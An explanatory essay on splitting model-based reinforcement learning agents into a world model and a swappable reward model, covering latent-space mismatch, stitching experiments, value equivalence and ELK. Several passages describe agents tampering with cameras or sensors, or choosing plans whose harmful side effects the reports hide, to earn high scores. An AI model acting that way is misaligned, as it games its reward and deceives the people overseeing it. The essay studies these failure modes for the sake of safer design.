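# Can a separately trained reward model be plugged into a planner? Separate and joint training in model-based reinforcement learning

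## What are the parts of a planning agent, and what would plugging in a reward model mean?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from the consequences of its actions. After each action the agent receives a number, the reward, that measures how good the result was, and it learns to maximize its total reward over time. Some agents learn only which actions tend to lead to high rewards. Others, called model-based, also learn to predict the results of actions, so they can compare courses of action before taking one.

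Such a comparison requires a prediction of what would happen and a judgement of how good it would be. Many model-based agents compute these with different networks, which suggests that designers could train a capable predictor once, then attach whichever scoring network expresses what they want. If this worked, a company could give a robot new duties without retraining it, or correct a bad objective after deployment. Whether it works is an engineering question that depends on what the parts are and what each one stores. This question is narrower than the orthogonality thesis in philosophy, which claims that almost any level of intelligence can in principle be combined with almost any final goal.

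### The parts

In a robot that carries parcels through a warehouse, an *encoder* network compresses each camera image into a vector of numbers, the *latent state* $z$. The *world model* takes a latent state and a possible action and predicts the next latent state. Feeding each prediction back into the model produces a *rollout*, one imagined sequence of future states. *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2018) introduced PlaNet, an agent for simulated control tasks that turns images of 64 by 64 pixels into a latent state of about 230 numbers. PlaNet plans entirely with latent states, without generating any future images.

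The *reward function* is the rule that defines how good an outcome is by the designers' standard. For the warehouse robot, let $p$ be a plan's progress on the delivery and $d$ the damage it causes, and let the true reward be $p - 5d$. In plan A, the robot delivers the parcel without damage, with $p = 1$ and $d = 0$, so the plan scores 1. In plan B, the robot cuts a corner, knocks over a stack of boxes and gets the parcel half way, with $p = 0.5$ and $d = 1$, so the plan scores $0.5 - 5 = -4.5$. The *reward model* is a network trained to approximate this rule. It takes a predicted state and returns a number, which can differ from the true reward.

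Reward covers a single moment, while the *value function* estimates the total future reward from a state, given how the agent will behave from there. A robot that has the parcel on board and a clear aisle ahead may have earned no reward yet, but its state still has a high value. Many agents also have a *policy*, a network that maps a state to an action without any search. The *planner* searches by proposing action sequences, using the world model to predict their outcomes, and picking the sequence with the best score.

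Usage in the literature is looser than this. *Bridging Imagination and Reality for Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Lee and colleagues, 2020) counts the reward model as one of four modules of the world model, alongside modules that encode observations, predict transitions and reconstruct images. This definition suits agents whose four modules are trained together. Asking whether the reward model can be swapped only makes sense under the narrower definition, in which the world model predicts outcomes and a separate reward model scores them.

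### One planning step

A planning agent goes through the same cycle each time it has to act. PlaNet's version runs as follows.

1. The encoder turns the latest observation, together with what came before it, into a latent state.
2. The planner draws 1,000 candidate sequences of 12 actions at random. The length of the sequences is the planning horizon, $H$.
3. The world model rolls each sequence out into a series of predicted latent states.
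4. The reward model scores every state along each rollout, and the planner adds up the scores.
5. The planner keeps the 100 best sequences, shifts its random draws towards them and repeats the search, for ten rounds in all.
6. The agent executes the first action of the resulting plan, drops the rest, observes what happened and starts again.

Engineers call the last step model predictive control. Constant replanning lets each new observation correct the errors of the previous prediction. Later agents mostly keep this cycle but change how they search for action sequences. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) describes TD-MPC, an agent that weights the best sequences by their scores and adds candidates from a learned policy to the random ones. *LeCropFollow* (2026) applies much the same method to navigation in crop fields, where looking several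 steps ahead lets a robot judge paths beyond a gap in the plants instead of reacting to a misleading camera view.

The quantity that the planner maximises is

$$\max_{a_0,\dots,a_{H-1}} \; \sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \gamma^t \, r(z_t) \; + \; \gamma^H \, V(z_H)$$

Here $a_0$ to $a_{H-1}$ are the actions of the candidate plan, $z_t$ is the latent state at step $t$ of the rollout, and $r(z_t)$ is the reward model's score for that state. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. $V(z_H)$ is the value function's estimate of the rewards after the horizon. The same argument applies to agents whose reward and value networks take the action as input along with the state, as in Hansen and colleagues' work.

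The final term can make up most of a plan's score. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a horizon of three steps, predicted rewards of 0, 0 and 1, and a final value $V$ of 2, the score is $0.81 + 0.729 \times 2 = 2.268$, and nearly two thirds of it comes from $V$. PlaNet has no value function and adds up only predicted rewards, so nothing beyond its twelve-step horizon affects its choice. Plans A and B above are also scored without a value function. Their horizon covers the whole delivery and nothing is discounted, so each plan's score is $p - 5d$.

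### Why the planner needs a reward model

When an agent acts in a simulator or under supervision, it receives a reward from outside after each real action, but it has to compute rewards for imagined states itself. PlaNet's search examines 10,000 sequences of 12 steps for a single decision, which requires about 120,000 scores, mostly for events that never happen. *JEPA-TTT* (2026), a method for adapting world models after deployment, fits a reward network beforehand. The stated reason is that, once deployed, its planner gets neither a goal image nor a reward from the environment.

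*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training agents on learned rewards, points out that using a reward model inside the search also lets the agent evaluate actions it never takes. The warehouse robot can find out that plan B breaks things without carrying it out. For this to work, according to the agenda, the reward model must be accurate about those untried actions too.

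In chess the condition is easy to meet, because the rules define the result exactly. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) treats a loss, a draw and a win as rewards of −1, 0 and +1 at the final move. A chess program still has to estimate the value of unfinished positions, since its search seldom reaches the end of the game, but those estimates can be checked against the final result.

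The warehouse has no rulebook that defines the reward. A scanner can count deliveries, but people judge case by case whether a dented box counts as damage and how a scratched shelf compares with a late parcel. The designers therefore have to collect scored examples and fit a reward model to them, and the model's accuracy will depend on which examples they collect.

Some planners use an image of the desired result instead of a learned reward. The encoder turns the image into a latent state, and the planner prefers rollouts that end close to it. This works only if a smaller distance means a better chance of reaching the goal. In one task in *World Model Control by Trajectory Reachability Metrics* (2026), an agent using the raw distance stops near a wall, while an agent using a measure based on reachability goes around through the doorway. A distance to the final state also ignores whatever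 happened on the way, which for the warehouse robot would include most of $d$.

### Three ways to obtain the reward model

The strongest planning agents of the past decade have most often trained all their parts together. MuZero, built by Schrittwieser and colleagues, has a single training loss that combines its errors in predicting reward, value and policy. That loss adjusts the encoder, the world model and the prediction networks at once. The latent state doesn't have to match the real board or screen; it only has to support those predictions. Hansen and colleagues likewise combine reward error, value error and an error for inconsistent latent predictions. They want their world model to represent only what helps to predict reward, which they consider far easier than modelling the whole environment. Training an agent this way fits its latent state to one reward and its reward model to that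 latent state.

A second arrangement fits the reward model later, on an existing world model. Plan2Explore, introduced in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models* (Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues, 2020), first explores without a task, looking for situations in which several predictors disagree. It is then given a reward function, which it uses to label the stored experience and fit a reward predictor that reads the latent states. In *JEPA-TTT*, the encoder and the reward network stay frozen after deployment while the world model's predictor keeps learning. Freezing the encoder preserves the meaning of the latent state, and freezing the reward network keeps the objective fixed, so plans can improve only through better predictions.

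In the fullest sense, plugging in a reward model means training it entirely separately, on its own inputs, such as photographs or written reports. The reward model then has no access to the planner's latent states, so someone must convert the planner's predictions into inputs it can process. *DRILL* (2026), a method that trains world models to improve robot policies, comes close to this. It tests three vision-language models (networks that take images and text) as the source of reward on LIBERO-Long, a set of long robot manipulation tasks. Its best variant had average success rates of 81.3%, 82.1% and 80.9% with the three models. This small spread suggests that the reward model was replaceable in that system. But *DRILL* uses reward to improve a policy rather than to rank plans in a search, so the experiment provides little evidence about a planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan.

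Many systems fall between these arrangements because their parts share some things and not others. In *MA-WAM* (2026), a planner for several agents at once, the reward network learns alongside the world model and from its predictions, but blocking the gradients (the signals that adjust a network's weights during training) keeps reward errors from altering the predictor. *Online World Modeling Enables Real-World Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observation* (Han, Nemekhbold and colleagues, 2026) trains a robot's encoder and world model only on observed transitions, so the reward does not shape them either. Its reward model still learns continually from what the robot does, so the training is joint in its data and update schedule but not in its gradients. "Joint training" can mean any of these three, and a claim about its benefits needs to specify which. Separate training in the strict sense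 means that the reward model receives neither gradients nor data from the planner that will use it.

### What a swap leaves out of date

If a new reward model scores the latent states correctly, the search uses the new rewards at the next decision, since it computes every $r(z_t)$ afresh. *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models* (2025) describes this as an advantage of planning, because the agent can reuse the same learned dynamics for different reward functions without any adaptation.

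The value function does not adapt in this way, because it estimates sums of the old reward under the old behaviour. Suppose the warehouse robot learned its value function when the reward was $p$ alone. For a state from which it will carry out plan B, the stored value is 0.5, but the correct value under $p - 5d$ is −4.5. If the planning horizon ends just before the collision, the new reward model does not score the damage. The planner then uses the old value of 0.5 and prefers plan B to standing still, which is worth 0.

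A stored policy also goes stale when the reward changes, since it maps each state to the action that was best under the old reward and contains no separate reward to replace. In a planner like TD-MPC, a stale policy does less harm than a stale value function, which makes the scores wrong. The old policy only contributes candidate action sequences, and the search can discard them if they score badly.

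Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, measured how far the effects of a local change in reward can spread. Their environments have two end points. One gives a reward of 4 at first and later only 1, and the other gives 2 throughout. This single change reverses the best course of action almost everywhere. After the change, the agent sees only the area around the devalued end point, so it has to use its world model to work out what the change means for all other states.

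In a small grid world, they compared three model-based agents that had learned the original task about equally well. The only one that adapted kept recomputing the values of states picked at random from the whole grid. One of the others updated only the state it was in, and the other used a model that predicted two steps ahead, which failed because its predictions were based on the old behaviour. The two agents that failed mostly wandered back and forth and earned nothing. A model-free agent did better by continuing to walk to the devalued end point and collecting its reward of 1, so updating only half of an agent's parts can apparently leave it worse off than updating none.

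This was a harder test than a clean swap, since the agents also had to learn the new reward from a narrow set of examples. Out-of-date values don't explain all of the results. PlaNet, which has no value function, adapted poorly in a larger version of the task, as did DreamerV2, which learns its policy from imagined rollouts. Wan and colleagues found other causes in that version, specific to agents that approximate their models with neural networks. They do think out-of-date values are part of the reason MuZero failed an earlier form of the test.

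In Han and colleagues' robot experiments, the reward model changes throughout training. The agent succeeded at picking up and placing an object 82% of the time with its planner, at its best checkpoint, and 16% of the time using the policy alone. Planning would be expected to help if the policy lags behind the changing reward, but it also helps for other reasons, so the lag can't explain the whole gap.

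The remedy is to recompute the stored parts. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* notes that a model-based agent can do this inside its world model, by propagating the changed rewards into its value estimates without new interaction with the environment. Sekar and colleagues do this for every new task by training a new policy and value function on imagined rollouts after fitting the reward predictor. Swapping the reward model then takes some computation but no new experience, provided that the old world model still predicts well in the states the agent visits under the new reward.

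## How can a reward model read the outcomes a planner imagines?

Both the search and the recomputing of stored values need a reward model that scores latent states correctly. A reward model trained elsewhere, on photographs or written reports, can't do this by default, because the format of the planner's latent states is learned rather than designed. The encoder and the world model are trained only to predict accurately, and many different encodings of the same situation allow equally accurate predictions.

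Designers can try to close this gap in four ways. They can turn the predicted states back into images and score those, fit a reward model to the latent states themselves, score a written description of each outcome, or train a translator that extracts particular concepts from the latent states.

### A worked mismatch

Suppose the warehouse robot's reward model learned from pairs of numbers, progress $p$ first and damage $d$ second, and computes $p - 5d$ correctly. The planner's latent state also consists of two numbers and contains the same information, but training happened to produce

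$$z_1 = p + d, \qquad z_2 = p - d$$

If an engineer connects the two parts without conversion, the reward model uses $z_1$ as progress and $z_2$ as damage, so it computes $z_1 - 5z_2$.

| | $p$ | $d$ | $z_1$ | $z_2$ | True reward | Score without conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan A (clean delivery) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| Plan B (cut corner, fallen boxes) | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 | −4.5 | 4 |

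The ranking is reversed. Substituting the definitions of $z_1$ and $z_2$ into $z_1 - 5z_2$ gives $-4p + 6d$, so the combined system penalises progress and rewards damage. No error message would appear, because the reward model takes any two numbers as input. The planner's search would work as well as before, but it would favour plans that knock over boxes.

To compute the true reward from $z_1$ and $z_2$, we first solve for the original quantities, $p = (z_1 + z_2)/2$ and $d = (z_1 - z_2)/2$. Substituting these into $p - 5d$ gives $-2z_1 + 3z_2$, which is 1 for plan A and −4.5 for plan B.

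The designers could find these weights without knowing how the latent state encodes anything, by choosing $w_1$ and $w_2$ so that $w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2$ matches the true reward of each plan. Plan A requires $w_1 + w_2 = 1$ and plan B requires $1.5w_1 - 0.5w_2 = -4.5$, and only −2 and 3 satisfy both. Two harmless deliveries would not have been enough, because $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal when there is no damage, so any two weights that add up to 1 would fit the examples perfectly. Weights of 1 and 0, for example, would give a reward of $p + d$, which increases when the robot breaks things. Real latent states have hundreds of dimensions and seldom encode anything so simply, so a real reward model needs far more examples, which still have to vary in everything the reward depends on.

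Suppose the world model keeps learning and its two numbers swap, so that $z_1 = p - d$ and $z_2 = p + d$. Its predictions are as good as before, but the old reader, $-2z_1 + 3z_2$, now computes $p + 5d$. Plan B's score rises from −4.5 to 5.5, while plan A's stays at 1. Every harmless plan keeps its correct score, so engineers who test the reader only on harmless plans would find nothing wrong. To score every plan correctly again, the reader has to become $3z_1 - 2z_2$. Real encoders tend to drift gradually rather than swap two numbers at once, but a fixed reader can't adjust to gradual drift either.

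### Scoring decoded images

Many world models come with a decoder, a network that turns a latent state back into an image. The camera determines the image format, so a reward model trained on ordinary photographs can at least process the decoder's output, and engineers can retrain the decoder whenever the latent states change. This comes closest to a standard interface between the planner and the reward model. But it takes a lot of computation, because a planner like PlaNet, which needs about 120,000 scores per decision, would have to generate an image for each one.

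A more serious weakness is that the reward now depends on how an outcome looks. In a familiar AI safety thought experiment, an agent's only goal is to fill the universe with paperclips. To score images for this goal, the designers would have to know what a universe full of paperclips looks like. The score would also ignore anything out of view. If it counts visible paperclips, it drops when the agent turns its camera away, so the agent does better by staring at the paperclips it has than by leaving to make more. Adding a camera or taking one offline for repairs also changes the score, even though the number of paperclips stays the same. Similarly, if the warehouse robot knocks over boxes behind its back, this would not lower its score. A reward model could take the whole history of images as input, but it would then have to infer what happened outside the frame, which is the world model's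 job.

Images can also mislead if the agent has interfered with them. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers a planner that searches for actions whose predicted outcomes look good on camera. Some of those actions tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The world model may predict the tampering correctly, but a reward model that receives only the resulting images has no access to that prediction.

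### Scoring latent states

Both problems are reasons to score the world model's estimate of the situation instead of its images. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2011) proposes a way to do this in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment from experience, then computes utility (Hibbard's term for the score to be maximised) from the state of that model. Hibbard was answering an argument by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring that several types of agent would, if they could, choose to replace their own observations with false ones that earn a perfect score.

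In one of Hibbard's examples, the environment consists of three on/off variables. The agent's sensors show two of them, and it earns 1 point whenever its action matches the third, hidden variable. Another action lets it replace its sensor readings with values of its choice. An agent that earned points for the readings themselves would use this action, but Hibbard's agent would only lose points by it, because it needs genuine readings to infer the hidden variable. One of the variables departs from its usual pattern with a probability of 1% at each step, so old readings soon stop being useful. Hibbard proves that this agent leaves its sensors alone once it has learned the right model, but he acknowledges that he has only worked examples and no general proof. He also acknowledges that in a fully predictable environment, an agent with an accurate model would gain nothing from continuing to observe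 it.

This solution requires the designers to refer to parts of a model that doesn't exist yet. Hibbard's agent starts with a specification, "the environment variable that is not observed", and searches its learned model for something that fits. For an agent in the physical world, the specification might be that John Smith is healthy, along with his address, photographs and recordings. Hibbard notes that a specification may match nothing in the learned model, or several things, and that the match may change as the agent learns more. He assumes that a matching algorithm exists. Designers can skip this step in chess, where they can program the whole model in advance, but they couldn't write a specification at all for a completely unknown environment.

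In a neural network planner, the specification usually consists of labelled examples. Engineers pass scored warehouse scenes through the encoder and fit a reward model to the resulting latent states. The reward model can't recover information about damage that the encoder discards. Even when the encoder keeps that information, the reward model is fitted to that version of the encoder. *JEPA-TTT* keeps the two matched by freezing the encoder, but a frozen encoder can't learn to make new distinctions. Designers who let the encoder learn can refit the reward model after each change if they have kept the original scenes and scores.

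The planner's other scoring network, the value function, normally takes latent states as input too. A reward can depend on something quite simple in the world, such as a scanner's beep or a supervisor's verdict. A value function has to distinguish between situations by where they lead. Two moments with identical camera images can have different values because the robot is heading for the right address in one and the wrong address in the other. Leaving chance aside, the value function is correct for a given reward if

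$$V(z_t) = r(z_t) + \gamma V(z_{t+1})$$

holds at every step along the path the agent would take. The equation requires a reward for each latent state. A reward model with its own input format therefore needs a conversion twice, for scoring rollouts and for bringing the value function up to date after a swap.

### Converting one latent space into another

A separately trained reward model may have its own encoder and therefore its own latent space. Engineers could then try to convert the planner's latent states into the ones the reward model learned to score. The closest experiments use agents that don't plan. In a method they call stitching, researchers split each trained agent into an encoder and a controller that picks an action from the latent state, then join one agent's encoder to another's controller.

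In *R3L*, Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2024) used CarRacing, a driving game seen from above, with different grass colours, a more distant camera and several variants of the driving task. When they joined one agent's encoder to another's controller without any adjustment, average scores ranged from −49 to 351, while agents trained as a whole scored over 800. Stitching failed even when both halves were trained on the same grass colour and task and differed only in their random seed, the starting point for training. Those pairs averaged 175 on green grass, 43 on red and 11 on blue, while whole agents averaged between 829 and 854 on these colours. The two encoders had learned from the same kind of images for the same purpose, but each still produced latent states that the other's controller couldn't use, as in the warehouse example.

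To address this, R3L describes each situation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference situations, called anchors. Two encoders may assign completely different numbers to a left-hand bend and still represent it as similar to the same other bends. With controllers trained on these similarities, stitched agents scored between 776 and 828 in most combinations. They did worse with the distant camera, and much worse on a task that required slow driving. Reusing parts also saves training time. Four agents that together cover four visual variants and four tasks take 13 hours to train, against 52 hours for all sixteen combinations.

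The similarities are stable only if the anchors are. Each training step changes the encoder, which changes the anchors' latent states and therefore the description of every other state. Ricciardi and colleagues slow this drift by averaging each anchor's new latent state with its previous one. According to *The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds* (2026), a later account of the same method, relative descriptions amplify the instability of reinforcement learning unless the anchors are stabilized.

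R3L also requires every controller to learn the new format from the start, which rules out plugging in an existing one. Ricciardi, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping representations in Reinforcement Learning via Semantic Alignment for Zero-Shot Stitching*, dropped this requirement with a method called SAPS. It leaves the trained networks alone and fits a conversion between them,

$$\tau(x) = Rx + b$$

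where $x$ is a latent state from one encoder, and the matrix $R$ and the offset $b$ turn it into a latent state that the other agent's controller can use. To fit $R$ and $b$, the researchers need pairs of observations that show the same situation to both encoders. They made these pairs by recolouring images, or by replaying the same actions in two copies of the game that differed only in appearance.

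The table gives average scores for some of the combinations in the two papers.

| Encoder and controller | No conversion | R3L | SAPS | Trained as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CarRacing, green grass, different seeds | 175 | 781 | 822 | 829 |
| CarRacing, distant-camera encoder, standard controller | 152 | 527 | 714 | 872 |
| CarRacing, standard encoder, slow-driving controller | 148 | 268 | 764 | 996 |
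| LunarLander, white background, different seeds | −413 | no result | 19 | 221 |

In CarRacing, a simple conversion recovered most of the lost performance, though the slow-driving result varied widely between runs (standard deviation 287). In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft on a platform, stitched agents scored far higher with conversion than without it, but still far below whole agents. With a controller trained for weaker gravity, SAPS barely helped, raising the score from −276 to −242.

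The LunarLander result matters more because the conversion looked successful by another measure. In both games, alignment raised the average similarity between the latent states of matched frames from 0.23–0.30 to 0.92–0.99, where 1 means that two vectors point the same way. Ricciardi and colleagues suspect that the small remaining errors push the spacecraft off course until it crashes. A high average similarity is therefore weak evidence that the converted states are good enough to act on.

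Engineers could easily obtain the paired observations for a reward model by running the same warehouse photographs through both encoders. But a conversion fitted to photographs would also have to work on states predicted by the world model, and none of these experiments tested that. Ricciardi and colleagues also expect a conversion of this form to work poorly between tasks with drastically different rewards, and the purpose of a swap is to replace the reward.

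### When the concepts change

A conversion like $\tau$ requires both networks to represent roughly the same distinctions, but an agent that keeps learning may come to describe the world in different terms. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) calls the states and objects in an agent's model its ontology. It gives the example of an agent whose goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which the agent defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent replaces classical physics with quantum physics, its new model may contain no clearly defined atoms, and the goal would then no longer refer to anything.

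De Blanc proposes a translation $\phi$ that maps each state of the new model to a probability distribution over states of the old one. The new utility of a state $s$ is then the average of the old utility function $U$ over $\phi(s)$. To find $\phi$, he looks for translations in both directions that let either model be used in place of the other. Translating a state into the old model, predicting the effect of an action there and translating the result back should give about the same answer as predicting it in the new model. The two models' predictions of the agent's sensor readings should also match.

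He tests this on an agent that wants to stand at the right-hand end of a corridor that it believes has four positions, and then discovers that there are five. In the best of ten runs, a search program matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second position with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It divided the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The translated goal is to stand at the right-hand end of the longer corridor, as intuition suggests.

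This goal was easy to translate because the agent's sensors detect the ends of the corridor. If the goal had been the third position of four, the same translation would assign a utility of 1 to the new fourth position and about 0.5 to the middle one. The old goal doesn't determine whether standing in the middle is half as good. A warehouse robot could face a similar question if its old reward had a single category for damage and it then learned to tell scuffed packaging from broken contents. The structure of the two models can show that the old category covers both, but people have to decide how bad each is.

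De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite list of states, requires the sensors and actions to stay the same, and takes too much computation for large models. The comparison with neural networks is also loose, since a planner's latent state has no list of states to match.

### Scoring descriptions

A sentence such as "the parcel arrived and a stack of boxes fell over" means the same thing whatever latent state a planner uses, so a reward model trained on written reports could in principle work with any planner. However, another network has to interpret the latent state to write the sentence, and it has to leave out almost all the detail.

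John Wentworth's essay *The Pointers Problem* explains why omissions are dangerous. Suppose an AI system tries to learn what someone wants by asking them to rank possible worlds. Nobody can examine an entire world, so the person has to rely on pictures, video or descriptions. If one world contains a genocide in a remote country that the pictures don't show, the person will rank it about level with an otherwise similar world, despite strongly preferring the one without the genocide. The system would have pointed out the difference only if it already treated the genocide as important. In the warehouse, the describer's designer has to decide beforehand which facts affect the reward, although the reward model was supposed to determine that.

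According to the essay, human values depend on latent variables in people's own models of the world, which are things they infer rather than observe directly. A customer cares whether the vase inside the box is intact, which a photograph of an undented box can't show. Sometimes nobody can check even afterwards. Someone who pays to have their name engraved on a space probe still cares whether it is there long after the probe has left. The planner's model might also contain nothing that corresponds to what a person cares about, such as whether their grandfather's ghost is at peace. A sensible converter would then report that it had found no match, but an ordinary neural network returns a number for any input.

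A system with a good command of language may well represent what people mean by "damage", perhaps better than its designers could define it. That would make the concept easier to find, but it wouldn't make the score depend on it. If the score is a supervisor's approval of a written report, a planner with a perfect model of what the supervisor wants could still pick a plan with a side effect that the report leaves out, because that plan gets the higher score.

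### Translating latent states into concepts

The last option keeps the reward rule in human terms and trains a translator to extract those terms from the latent state. For the warehouse, the translator would output $p$ and $d$, and the formula $p - 5d$ would give the reward. Designers could then change the weight on damage without retraining any network. If the encoder changed, they would only have to refit the translator.

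The translator has to learn from labels, and the obvious way to get them is to have people watch recordings and judge what happened. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of work by Christiano, Cotra and Xu, describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Prizes for ELK proposals*, a call for ways of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), distinguishes two maps that such training might produce. Direct translation converts what the AI's model represents into the corresponding human concepts. The human simulator converts only the observations, such as what the cameras will show, and fills in the rest with what a person would conclude from them.

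Suppose the boxes in plan B fall behind a shelf, where no camera can see them. The world model predicts the collision from the robot's speed and path, so its latent state contains $d = 1$. A direct translator outputs that 1, and the plan scores −4.5. A human simulator predicts that a person watching the footage would see nothing wrong, so it outputs $d = 0$. The plan then scores 0.5, higher than the score for standing still.

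Labels from recordings don't reliably prevent this. Both translators give the same answers, and so have the same training error, wherever people judge correctly. If people miss hidden damage, the labels are wrong, and training penalises the direct translator for answering correctly. Warehouse staff could walk behind the shelf and correct those labels. The problem is worst when no inspection would reveal the truth. *Prizes for ELK proposals* argues that such cases may be unavoidable, because training can produce kinds of understanding that people with similar resources couldn't reach through comprehensible science.

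Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a training rule meant to favour direct translation. The rule rewards translators whose answers are harder to predict or respond more to changes in the latent state, because a human simulator ignores much of what that state contains. But a translator can satisfy the rule by using the latent state as a source of random numbers to pick among the situations a person would consider compatible with the footage. Its answers vary as required but are still about what a person would believe. If simulating a person is much simpler than translating directly, this trick is also simpler than direct translation, so training may well find it first. The center looks for methods that work in the worst case, so this counterexample shows that the rule can fail, but not how often it would.

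*Finding Goals in the World Model*, a proposal from a 2022 training programme for alignment researchers, tries to avoid labelling individual outcomes. It trains a world model purely for predictive accuracy, then searches the model for its representation of a particular person, the operator, and infers what the operator values. A candidate utility function counts as likely if it is simple and the operator's behaviour scores higher on it than random behaviour would. The inferred utility function takes sequences of latent states as input, so a planner can use it directly. Repeating the inference as the world model improves would in theory keep the utility function compatible with the model.

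The proposal relies on steps that nobody knows how to carry out in a large network. Finding the operator requires identifying all the computations that a neural world model represents, and according to the proposal, it is unclear even in principle how to do this. The search might also pick out chess programs or thermometers, which pursue simple goals very effectively. If the world model's concepts are far from human ones, the preference for simple utility functions would favour goals that are simple in the model's terms but strange to humans. The proposal demonstrates the inference only on a toy example, with small fixed lists of possible goals, behaviours and environments.

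## When can a world model serve a reward it was not trained on?

However the planner reads an imagined outcome, the latent state must contain the information the new reward needs. If that reward gives two outcomes different scores, the world model has to give them different latent states. Whether it does depends mostly on what the model learned to predict and what experience it was trained on.

### What the latent state has to keep

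Suppose engineers trained the warehouse robot's world model only to predict delivery, and its latent state is the single number $z = p$. In plan B, the robot gets the parcel halfway and knocks over a stack of boxes. In a new plan C, it also gets the parcel halfway, but stops without touching anything.

| | $p$ | $d$ | $z$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan B (cut corner, fallen boxes) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −4.5 |
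| Plan C (half way, no damage) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A reward model that takes $z$ as input has to give both plans the same score, however large the model is and however many examples it is trained on. If the two plans are equally common in its training data, a score of −2 minimises the squared error, which is off by 2.5 for each plan. Any other score is further off for one of them. When the latent state consisted of $p + d$ and $p - d$, it mixed progress and damage but preserved both, so a refitted reward model could separate them. Refitting cannot help here because $z$ is the same for both plans.

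The latent state also has to keep whatever will cause the difference later. Before the robot reaches the corner, no boxes have fallen and $d$ is 0 in both plans. Whether they will fall depends on the robot's speed and on where the boxes stand, so a model that ignores the boxes can't predict the damage. Vakalis (2026), in *What a World Model Represents Is Three Questions*, calls the smallest set of quantities that suffices to answer given questions up to a given horizon the *task closure*. This set can include more than the quantities the questions ask about. For example, a signal that rises and falls regularly has a single value at any moment, but predicting it takes two numbers, because it passes through the same value when rising and when falling.

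Even a model that keeps the quantities a new reward depends on may predict them badly. A new reward usually favours new behaviour, such as driving slowly around corners, and the model's training data may contain little of it.

### Value equivalence

Engineers seldom need a model that is right about everything. Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define how accurate a model has to be for a particular use. They start from the Bellman update, the basic step in calculating how good a policy $\pi$ is:

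$$\mathcal{T}_\pi v(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r(s, A) + \gamma \, v(S') \,\right]$$

Here $A$ is the action that the policy picks in state $s$, $S'$ is the state that follows, and $v$ is any function that assigns a number to each state. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over chance events. Repeating the update from any starting $v$ leads to the policy's true value function.

A learned model has its own approximate rewards and transitions, which give a slightly different update, $\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi$. The model is *value equivalent* to the real environment, with respect to a set of policies $\Pi$ and a set of functions $\mathcal{V}$, if

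$$\tilde{\mathcal{T}}_\pi v = \mathcal{T}_\pi v \quad \text{for all } \pi \in \Pi \text{ and } v \in \mathcal{V}$$

The model only has to predict a next state for which the functions in $\mathcal{V}$ have the right average value, even if the state itself is wrong. Suppose that cutting the corner really leads to plan B's outcome, but the model predicts plan C's. Leaving aside immediate rewards and discounting, the function $v = p$ gives 0.5 in both cases, so the model is adequate for this function. For $v = p - 5d$, the real update gives −4.5 and the model's gives 0.5, so the same model is inadequate.

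Each additional policy or function rules out some models. Grimm and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the number of dimensions in which the remaining models can differ. In an environment with ten states and four actions, with policies that cover every action, this limit falls by 40 for each independent function, from 360 with one function to zero with ten. Only the exact model then qualifies, so a model that has to serve every possible reward must reproduce the environment perfectly.

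A short list of functions can cover many rewards. Grimm and colleagues prove that, for models that already have the immediate rewards right, equivalence for a list of functions extends to every weighted sum of them. A model that gives correct averages for $p$ and $d$ separately therefore works for $p - 5d$, $p - 20d$ and any other weighting. It may not work for a reward that isn't a weighted sum of the two. If corner-cutting causes damage of 0 or 1 with equal probability, a model that always predicts 0.5 has the right average for $d$. But the real average of $d^2$ is 0.5 and the model's is 0.25, so the model would give the wrong average for a reward that penalises the square of the damage.

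Grimm and colleagues use the same definition to argue for training a model with its purpose in mind. They prove that when a network is too small to represent everything, fitting it to predict transitions as accurately as possible can produce a model that isn't value equivalent, even if the network could have represented one that is. For example, a small warehouse model might use its capacity on reflections and box labels and get the collision wrong.

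### How well MuZero's model handles unfamiliar behaviour

MuZero's training largely follows this advice, since its loss counts only errors in predicting reward, policy and value. The model predicts these step by step along a recorded stretch of play. Its policy should match how often the search tried each action, and its value should match the real rewards over the next few steps plus the search's estimate of the rest. Training therefore penalises the model for merging two positions only if their rewards, policies or values differ.

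*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) relates this loss to a stricter version of the definition, in which the model must give each policy its correct long-run value. A simplified form of MuZero's loss gives an upper bound on the model's error in these values. But the values are all for a single reward, and the policies are those the agent has already used to collect data.

In *What model does MuZero learn?*, He, Moerland and colleagues (2023) tested how well the resulting models evaluate other policies. They trained 30 agents each in Cart Pole (balancing a pole on a cart) and Lunar Lander, and 20 in the Atari game Breakout, then compared the rewards each model predicted for a sequence of actions with the rewards the sequence earned. For an agent's own behaviour, the predictions were almost perfect over short horizons and got worse over longer ones, up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander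 and five in Breakout.

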